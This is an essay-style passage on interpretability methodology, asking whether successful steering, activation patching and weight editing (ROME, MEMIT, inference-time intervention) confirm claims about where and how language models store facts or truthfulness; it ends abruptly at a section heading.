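# Whether successful steering and model editing validate mechanistic explanations

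## The argument from control to explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by studying its internal computation. These explanations are hard to check because a large language model contains billions of numbers, and a researcher who suspects that a small part of it handles honesty, or where landmarks are, cannot confirm this by inspection. Researchers usually check an explanation with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what else changes. If the output shifts as the explanation led them to expect, they count the result in its favour. How strongly the result supports the explanation is partly a technical question and partly an old problem in the philosophy of science.

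### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer of the network adds its output. Leaving aside a normalising step, a layer does this:

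stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Attention heads move information between positions, so the model's computation at the word "plays" can depend on an earlier "Jordan". The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. Alpaca-7B, the fairly small model used in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all, and its stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position.

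The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. Many different parts of the model can therefore shift the final output in the same direction.

A network's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one input to the next. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for a direction in the activations (a particular pattern across the whole vector) rather than a single neuron.

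### Steering, clamping, patching and weight editing

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards some trait or task. To build a steering vector for positive sentiment, a researcher can record the activation on the word "love", record it on the word "hate", and subtract the second from the first. A single pair gives an unreliable vector, so a common refinement averages over N pairs of contrasting examples. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the formula, here slightly simplified:

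v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here a(x) is the activation at a chosen layer on input x, xᵢ⁺ is an example with the trait, and xᵢ⁻ is its counterpart without it. The researcher multiplies v by a chosen strength and adds it to the activation at that layer as the model generates text.

Before clamping features, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large learned vocabulary. People can often name what a feature responds to. Clamping holds one feature at a chosen value regardless of the input. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a feature associated with dangerous code. When they clamped it to a high value, the safety-trained model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a well-known security flaw.

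Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate it with capital cities. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and saves the activations. The prompt "The capital of Germany is" gives "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carried something the answer depends on. In a variant called distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers use training to find a direction or subspace of the activation that, when copied, changes the output as their hypothesis predicts.

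These interventions last only for the run, whereas model editing changes selected weights, so its effect persists. ROME, a well-known method, adds a simple correction (a rank-one matrix) to one weight matrix in one MLP block. A researcher might use it to make the model continue the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain".

### Mechanisms and causes

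A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour in terms of its parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce that behaviour. To explain a mechanical clock, for example, one names its parts, says what each does, and shows how their arrangement turns the hands at the right rate. Millière and Buckner contrast this with mere redescription. One could write out a language model as a mathematical function, correct in every detail, and be no closer to knowing why it answered a particular question as it did.

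Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can read all the weights. They lack a simpler algorithm that a person can follow and that is still faithful to the computation. If the algorithm doesn't have to be faithful, an interpreter is free to tell a "just-so" story.

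*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which traces the different meanings of the word, gives a small example of a mechanistic explanation. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B using induction heads. Some attention heads pick out an earlier A, and others attend to the token after it, B. This explanation identifies parts, what they do and how they are arranged. It is incomplete because it leaves out how the model recognizes ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. In the narrow technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish, an interpretation is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any study of a model's internals.

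Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The causal requirement is justified because a probe may succeed even when nothing later in the model depends on that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with sensitive enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

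Interventions avoid this problem, and the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation explains why. In Millière and Buckner's version, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates why the intervention must be of a suitable kind. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. If an experimenter sets the barometer's dial by hand according to the air pressure, the dial and the storm will still be correlated, although neither causes the other. Similarly, if a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being given a pill cheered them up, the doctor's act caused the recovery, but not through the drug. A proper intervention is "surgical", meaning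 that it can affect Y only through X.

Neural networks seem ideal for this because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set every variable in them exactly, which nobody can do with brains or economies. But Woodward's minimal condition requires only that *some* intervention work, and in a model whose layers all add to a shared stream, a large enough change at any of a great many places will alter the output. An intervention that sets the numbers precisely can also change more than the intended concept. The words "love" and "hate" may differ in more than sentiment, and if they do, adding the difference between their activations changes those other things too, much as the doctor altered the patients' mood along with their medication. Philosophers of explanation, including Woodward, require more than the minimal condition for a good explanation.

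### The inference

Set out in steps, the argument from control to explanation goes like this:

1. Researchers hypothesise that part P of the model does job J.
2. If P does J, then a certain change to P should change the output in a certain way.
3. They make that change to P.
4. The output changes as expected.
5. So the hypothesis that P does J is confirmed.

As a matter of pure logic, step 5 does not follow, since something else about P might have produced the same result. That is no special embarrassment, because most empirical testing has this shape. What matters is how likely step 4 would have been if the hypothesis were false. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observed change. Then:

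odds on H after the test = odds on H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose that H starts at even odds and that the edit would work 95% of the time if H were true. If the edit would work only 5% of the time if H were false, a success raises the probability of H from 50% to 95%. If it would work 90% of the time if H were false, a success raises the probability to only about 51%. Researchers can't tell from a successful edit alone how often it would work if H were false.

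The pattern is very common. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lists fourteen studies that identified which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour or holds a piece of information, and checked this localization by editing the model at that place. Ten edited neurons or layers, and four edited directions, the earliest being a 2013 paper on word vectors. One of the fourteen, by Dai and colleagues, identified "knowledge neurons" for particular facts, then turned them up or down to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Wang and Veitch describe nearly the same procedure as a four-step template and cite seventeen studies for it, on subjects that include refusal, gender bias, grammatical agreement and judging which of two numbers is greater. Only two studies appear on both lists, so together the lists contain twenty-nine.

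Those who rely on the pattern have a serious case. Sawant and Krejčí call steering and related interventions "one of the most direct ways to test" whether a feature merely correlates with a model's behaviour or has a causal influence on it. They are right, and such tests are an advance on probing, but having some causal influence is much less than doing job J. Geiger and colleagues go further, describing causal explanation and manipulation as "intrinsically linked". If researchers understand which components store the variables of the high-level algorithm, they will be able to control the model by intervening on those components. But this infers control from understanding, whereas the five-step argument has to infer understanding from control, and Geiger and colleagues say that the ability to control a model does not imply a successful analysis of it.

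Even using interventions only to weed out bad hypotheses is less safe than it looks. If researchers change P and nothing happens, P may still do J. Sawant and Krejčí describe work on induction heads in which researchers disabled the strongest head, which had been doing the job, and weaker ones took over at once with almost no loss of accuracy.

Hase and colleagues take a middle position. They write that editing at the suggested place "seems like a reasonable validation step", but by itself it does not establish that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that this place is necessary for the effect, or that it is the best one to choose. It also does not rule out making the same change elsewhere in the network. They had reason for caution because they had found that the success of edits to facts in the model GPT-J was almost unrelated to where a standard method located those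 facts.

### Four claims that a success might support

Part of the trouble is that "P does J" runs together several claims, which need different evidence:

- The influence claim: changing this part changes the behaviour.
- The location claim: this part, and not others, is where the behaviour or information resides.
- The content claim: this part represents a particular thing, such as truthfulness or a city.
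- The natural-use claim: the unedited model relies on this part, in this way, on ordinary inputs.

The first can be true while the other three are false. Imagine a passenger who knows nothing about cars and thinks the handbrake is a lever that sets the speed. When the driver raises it a little to test this, the car slows down. Raising it further slows the car more, and lowering it lets the car pick up speed again. The passenger's predictions have all come true, and the passenger can now control the car's speed, at least by reducing it, but is still wrong about what the lever does.

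The influence claim is true of it, but the location claim is false, because the accelerator, the gears and the brake pedal also change the speed, and most of them do it better. Wang and Veitch make a similar distinction between weak and strong localization. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localized somewhere if an edit there can modify it, which any successful edit trivially shows. In the strong sense, the location must be unique, or at least necessary. A researcher who hopes to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads needs strong localization. Wang and Veitch allow that something between the two may be useful, but not if a random location works equally well, which is what they found when they steered a model towards truthful answers.

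The content claim fails too. In ordinary driving the lever sits in the same position at 30 kilometres an hour as at 100, so it carries no information about speed. Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosophical literature, give three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a feature. It must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature, as a speedometer does on a car with the wrong size of tyres. A successful edit is evidence mainly for the second condition. Suppose an edit makes a model write as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The edited part may have held the tower's location, but the edit could also have worked if that part merely raised the score of the word "Rome" on such prompts.

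Controlling a model's output through a component does not show that the model naturally uses that component. A handbrake can slow a car, but drivers on an ordinary journey leave it down and control their speed with the pedals. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case in networks, where a hidden vector could have the same value on every possible input. Patching that vector from one run into another would never make a difference, but steering can push it to a value that no input produces, and the output may then change. Patching whole activations avoids this mistake because the copied values come from real inputs. It still does not establish natural use, since a copied value can be normal in its original run and yet combine with the rest of the other run in a way that no ordinary input would produce.

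## Editing facts in GPT-J and where causal tracing places them

Factual recall is a good test case for whether a successful edit supports anything beyond the influence claim. Researchers have a popular method for finding where a model holds a fact and another for changing the fact, so they can check whether the two agree. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both methods. It breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the object is Seattle, and the words between them express the relation. The model reads the sentence up to the object and must predict it.

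### Tracing the Space Needle

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that uses a deliberately damaged input. It takes three runs:

1. The clean run. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves its activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. The corrupted run. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer make out what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
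3. The restored run. The noise stays, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute from it as usual.

The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Suppose, for illustration, that restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.47. The effect would be 0.47 − 0.001 = 0.469. The noise had lowered the probability by 0.922, so restoring the activation would recover about half of the loss. A large effect means that the activation carries enough information about the subject to restore the answer, but not that the model needs that activation to produce it.

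Restoring the MLP output of a single layer has little effect, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues used a window of ten. The method was therefore unlikely to identify a single layer precisely.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. They also found large effects in the last layers, just before the answer, as expected, because the answer has to be in the residual stream by then. The effects at the subject's last token were a new finding. MLP outputs there had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

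*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* proposes a mechanism based on its causal tracing results. As the model processes the end of the subject's name, MLP blocks in the middle layers look up memorised properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then copy that information to the end of the sentence. This is a mechanistic explanation in the full sense. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which affects what an edit can prove.

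### Writing "Paris" into one matrix

To test the mechanism they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each MLP block ends in a weight matrix W, which takes in a vector k and puts out a vector v = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory, in which the key k stands for the subject and the value v carries what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. Call the average k*.
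2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to keep the rest of its picture of the building intact.
3. Write the new pair into the matrix while disturbing other pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

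The matrix C summarises the keys that W usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. When Ŵ multiplies k*, the denominator of Λ cancels. The result is Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the edited matrix returns the new value for the Space Needle. A key that has little overlap with C⁻¹k* gets almost the same value as before. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

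Step 2 mostly determines what a successful edit can prove. The search selects v* for its effect on the output, without considering how the model represented Seattle. If some vector at that place can change the answer to "Paris", the search will tend to find it, whether or not the model stored the Space Needle's location there.

The formula works for any layer, so a researcher has to choose one, and causal tracing guided that choice. Averaged over many facts, the tracing effects were large in early and middle MLP layers, and layer 6 became the default for GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. As a check, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were large. They concluded that they had an understanding "not only of where factual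 associations are stored, but also how".

### 652 facts, one at a time

That check compared averages, so Hase and colleagues asked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They took a tenth of CounterFact, the collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues had assembled for testing edits, and kept the 652 cases in which GPT-J already gave the true answer. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work well for facts that peak near layer 6 and less well for the others.

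They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after(Paris) − P before(Paris)) / (1 − P before(Paris))

If the edit raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.98, for example, the rewrite score would be 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98. Every fact was edited at each of nine layers. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's rewrite score and its tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to score very slightly lower on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

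They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in scores each factor explained, as a value from 0 to 1 called R². R² was 0.947 for the choice of layer alone, 0.016 for the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 for both together.

Perhaps inserting a new fact was simply the wrong task to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants, each closer to tracing in some respect. For the Space Needle they would be:

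- Tracing Reversal: make the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure: make "Seattle" less likely.
- Fact Amplification: make "Seattle" more likely than it already is.
- Fact Forcing: make the model answer "Seattle" even with noise on the subject.

They ran each editing problem with ROME, with MEMIT and with two versions of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the chosen weights directly on the desired answer while limiting how far they can change. Only Fact Forcing showed a notable link between tracing effect and edit success. With fine-tuning over five layers, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666, about 3% of the variance. With ROME it added 0.3%. In the other problems it never added more than about 1.5%. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing, which they think explains the link. Even in Fact Forcing, always picking an early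 or middle layer would have produced better edits than following the tracing results.

### Is there anything left to explain?

An obvious objection is that if nearly every edit scores close to 100%, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

The objection is partly right. The paper's figures imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is roughly what one would get if edits at eight layers almost always worked and edits at layer 28 almost always failed. So the 0.947 for the choice of layer mostly reflects the failure of edits at the last layer, and provides little evidence about the choice between layer 6 and layer 17. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 is also weak evidence, since the average score there was 99%.

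But Hase and colleagues also reported scores with more room to vary. The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer carries over to a reworded prompt. The neighbourhood score measures whether similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, keep their old answers. The overall score averages these two with the rewrite score. For ROME, the R² values were:

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
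|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Overall | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

For paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained, and adding tracing effects accounts for only 2.4 points of that. Even this small gain doesn't mean that stronger tracing effects went with better edits, because the combined regression lets the relationship run in a different direction at each layer. In the plots for the overall score, the relationship was somewhat negative at most layers. Near-ceiling scores weaken the headline figures, but they don't explain the lack of a link between tracing effects and edit success.

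Measurement error is a more serious worry. If tracing locates facts unreliably, its results won't predict anything, including edits. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such experiments, gives some examples. Tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when the prompt changed from "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". These are only two landmarks, and the Eiffel Tower prompts don't all ask quite the same thing. Still, rephrasing a prompt presumably doesn't change where the model stores a fact, so a four-layer shift suggests measurement error.

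Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger tracing window, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a different localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. None of these checks revealed a useful link between tracing effects and editing success. This makes it unlikely that one quirk of causal tracing produced the result, though the checks can't rule out that all such methods are noisy for single facts.

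### Whether the edit or the tracing is at fault

The result most clearly weakens a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored. Suppose we hypothesize that a particular fact is stored around layer 6. Judging by causal tracing, an edit at layer 6 succeeds almost every time whether the fact is stored there or elsewhere. By the odds formula given earlier, a success therefore barely changes the odds that the hypothesis is true.

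Hase and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the two methods answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where activations carry information about the answer in an ordinary run, whereas successful editing depends on where a change would best alter the answer. Tracing could therefore be entirely right about where the information is without helping anyone choose where to edit. But Hase and colleagues recognise that if the questions differ, "editing experiments will not provide further evidence for localization conclusions". The many studies that validated a localization by editing would then lose that support.

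Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated the pattern. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, so an edit at layer 9 should work even if the fact is stored at layer 13. But if edits should work at all these layers, a success at one of them doesn't show where the fact was stored. Edits to GPT-J also succeeded at layers 1 and 25, which the conjecture doesn't cover because they aren't middle layers.

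The evidence for the location claim is stronger for tokens than for layers. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at tokens other than the subject's last token, the edits often failed to generalise or affected other subjects. This result is some evidence for the claim, because the test could have contradicted it. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last subject token, though they would prefer a fact-by-fact analysis here as well.

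Later work has mostly confirmed this division. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On average, they found the same early-to-middle MLP region at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

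Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested layers in three models to find the best one for editing each fact. One fixed layer per model usually did nearly as well. For GPT-2 XL on a standard set of questions, the fixed layer reached 99.9% accuracy on the edited facts, against 100% for layers chosen fact by fact. On a harder biographical dataset, the fixed layer reached 83%, layers chosen fact by fact 89%, and a layer chosen by tracing 69%. They also proposed a way to choose the layer from gradients, which usually beat tracing. Tracing still beat a random choice, so averaged tracing has some practical value. But which layer is good to edit seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact, which is a problem for anyone who treats a successful edit as evidence of where a particular fact is stored.

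Some work still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J the tracing effects for formulas and descriptions of rules peak at layers 2 to 4, while the effects for instances of the rules peak at layers 13 to 15. It treats these peaks as storage patterns and edits each range of layers accordingly. The peaks may well reflect a real difference in how GPT-J processes the two kinds of text, but given Hase and colleagues' results, the success of the edits would be poor evidence for that difference.

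### Overriding a fact without replacing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where the fact isn't stored because it overrides the information held in other layers. One sufficiently strong addition to the residual stream might outweigh the contributions of five or ten other layers, earlier or later. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

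They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily badly damages a model. Meng and colleagues had supported their conjecture by saying that swapping layers does little damage. Both groups cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues. Perhaps both are right about different swaps, but neither has much of an argument without saying which swaps they mean.

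Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for overriding in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited Llama-3-8B with ROME, and the model gave the new answer to every plain test prompt. When they put an encyclopedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the model went back to the old answer in 55% of cases. They traced the reversions partly to attention heads in later layers, which were still adding information about the old answer at the end of the sentence.

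We would expect this if the edit had overridden the old fact without removing it. But Xie and colleagues selected their test cases for producing reversions, so 55% is not the rate for edits in general. The added text is also about the old answer, so the heads may have been copying some information from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory.

*How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) offers a smaller clue. Across three models and four editing methods, edits worked less well when the new answer had been improbable beforehand, though for ROME in GPT-J the correlation was only 0.06. The prior probability of the old answer made no significant difference. If editing erased the old fact, one might expect firmly held facts to be harder to edit.

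Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, studied how an edit changes a model's computation. They used a stand-in network trained to reproduce the work of the MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B with features that people can often interpret. After a single MEMIT edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the stand-in accounted for much less of the computation on prompts about the edited fact, with a median drop of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fitted neighbouring facts about as well as before. The edited model therefore appears to produce "Rome" partly by means that the unedited model didn't use, which counts against the natural-use claim. However, part of the route also works in the unedited model. When Friedman and Song took features that had become active only after the edit and switched them on in the unedited model, the score of the new answer rose by 9.98, compared with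 5.90 for an equal number of features picked for their general influence on that answer.

ROME's formula does not require the new value to use a direction that the model relies on. The value might instead use a dormant direction, a possibility covered in the discussion of copied directions below.

### Grammar, edited with the same tools

The idea that MLP blocks store facts is called the knowledge neuron thesis, after the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified, two to five for each fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested the thesis by applying the same tools to grammatical agreement, which is not a fact about the world.

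English requires "this book" but "these books". Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word like "this" or "these", and used Dai and colleagues' method to find the neurons responsible for the choice in the language model BERT. They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Setting this neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that were not used in the search.

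By the usual standards, the intervention confirmed the localization, but the neuron didn't quite follow the grammatical rule. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. It also didn't determine the model's choice between the right and wrong form, since suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of those decisions.

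Niu and colleagues then tested ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended seeing a lawyer about a toothache but still a dentist about tooth pain. After a third, it wrote "the authors near the taxi drivers is" but still used a plural verb after "the pilots near the taxi drivers". On larger test sets, ROME changed the targeted answer at least 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues argue that the MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

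The grammatical experiments alone don't prove this, because MLP blocks could hold both facts and grammar. The failures with reversals and synonyms are better evidence, but only against the richer claim that the edited part represents what the capital of Canada is, however the question is worded. A simple memory from names to answers would produce the same failures. ROME's key comes from the words of the subject, so there is no particular reason to expect an edit to "toothache" to affect "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had also said that their edits work in only one direction and that reversing a statement needs a second edit. The test with "Rome is the capital of" is also a little unfair, since "Italy" is still a correct answer and the edit didn't contradict it.

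Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their conclusion that a better mechanistic understanding may not help change a model's behaviour. They argue that the understanding was too narrow because it concentrated on MLP blocks and ignored the attention heads and the rest of the circuit that produces the decision.

### What should change along with the fact

If an edit really made a model represent the Space Needle as being in Paris, the model should also answer that it is in France and that a visitor could see it and the Louvre on the same day. Zhong and colleagues built an early test of this, MQuAKE, from questions that require several steps of reasoning from an edited fact. Cohen and colleagues built another, RippleEdits, which checks facts implied by or related to the edit.

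*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for editing GPT-J with ROME on data from Cohen and colleagues. The edited model produced the new answer 99.2% of the time. Accuracy was 74.1% when the question used another name for the subject. On questions that required reasoning from the new fact, accuracy was 29.2%, compared with 18.6% for the unedited model. On the new fact's logical implications, it was 16.1%, compared with 14.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

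GPT-J could answer many of the questions when researchers put the new fact and helpful examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It scored 61.5% on reasoning and 59.0% on logical implications.

These results don't quite refute the content claim. The model may have memorised separately that the Space Needle is in the United States, in which case even a perfect replacement of the city would leave the country unchanged. ROME's search also penalises changes to the model's general description of the subject, which might prevent some of the consequences. But the results fit well with the explanation that the edit makes "Paris" more likely after "Space Needle" and does little else.

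Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested that explanation by adding the word "not" to prompts. A typical edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still answered "English". All nine editing methods tested failed this way on all four datasets. Accuracy also fell sharply when the models had to judge the new fact true or false instead of stating it. When Liu and colleagues made the edit with a sentence containing "is not English", the models again tended to say "English".

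ROME's design suggests why. It writes the new value at the end of the name "Darrieux", before the model processes "is" or "is not". If the value represented a mother tongue, later layers could still use it correctly in a negative sentence, but if it only raises the score of the word "English", they will produce "English" either way. Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input forces a chosen output. The comparison is partly fair, but the failures count against editing only to the extent that the same models handle negation correctly before editing.

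The same design also leads to wrong answers to other questions about the same subject. Pan and colleagues note that after an edit changes the location of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, a model may answer "Los Angeles" to unrelated questions about the Games. In their GPT-J tests, ROME preserved the right answers to other questions about the subject only 37.4% of the time.

They blame imprecise localization, and their remedy is the strongest support for the view that localization can help editing. Their method finds individual neurons with a strong direct effect on the old answer and changes only the weights attached to them. It preserved 84.2% of the other answers and produced the new one 99.8% of the time. Since it also differs from ROME in how it changes the weights, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finding the right neurons. Greater precision also did little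 to improve how the model handled the consequences of the edit. Accuracy on reasoning rose to 37.4%, but accuracy on logical implications was 17.5%, less than three points above the unedited model.

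## Steering truthfulness through selected and random attention heads

ROME searches for whatever vector produces the new answer, so a sceptic could attribute its success at nearly every layer of GPT-J to the search. Steering with an average difference between activations involves no such search, and it can fail at randomly chosen places. These failures seem to give us a reason, which we lacked for the fact edits, to think that the intervention would not have worked if the hypothesis about location were false.

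### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model answered truthfully. They suspected that the model held information about the truth that its answers did not reflect.

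Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model questions followed by true or false answers, and record the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token. Each output is a list of 128 numbers.
2. Train a separate probe on each head to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on answers held back from training, while many did no better than chance.
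3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48 for LLaMA-7B, and Wang and Veitch later used 16.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. This gives a "truthful" direction.
5. While the model writes an answer, push each selected head's output in that direction at every token.

Leaving out the MLP block, the edited layer computes:

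stream after = stream before + Σ W_h (o_h + α σ_h θ_h)

The sum runs over the layer's heads, where o_h is the output of head h and W_h is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. The truthful direction θ_h is set to zero for heads outside the selection, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The strength α was 15 in the main experiments, so the edit moved each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations, presumably much further than any ordinary question would.

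In Alpaca-7B, the edit raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well by always replying "I have no comment". Two tests on LLaMA-7B suggested that both the direction and the choice of heads mattered. Pushing in a random direction raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the truthful direction. Editing every head gave 35.4%.

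Li and colleagues made "no claims about mechanistically understanding" what the edit does inside the model. But they concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play an outsized role in processing truthfulness, which is a location claim and probably also a natural-use claim.

### Sixteen random heads

Wang and Veitch first strengthened the case for that conclusion. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads from Alpaca-7B, computed truthful directions for them in the same way, and tried a range of steering strengths. The selected heads clearly did better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

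This looks like good evidence under the odds formula. If the selected heads had no particular connection to truthfulness, editing them should have worked about as badly as editing the others.

However, the method uses the same activations to select heads and to estimate the direction to add. A head whose probe barely beats chance may also yield a poor estimate of the direction, so editing that head could fail even if a better edit there would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore proposed judging a location by the best edit available there.

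### Training the best edit

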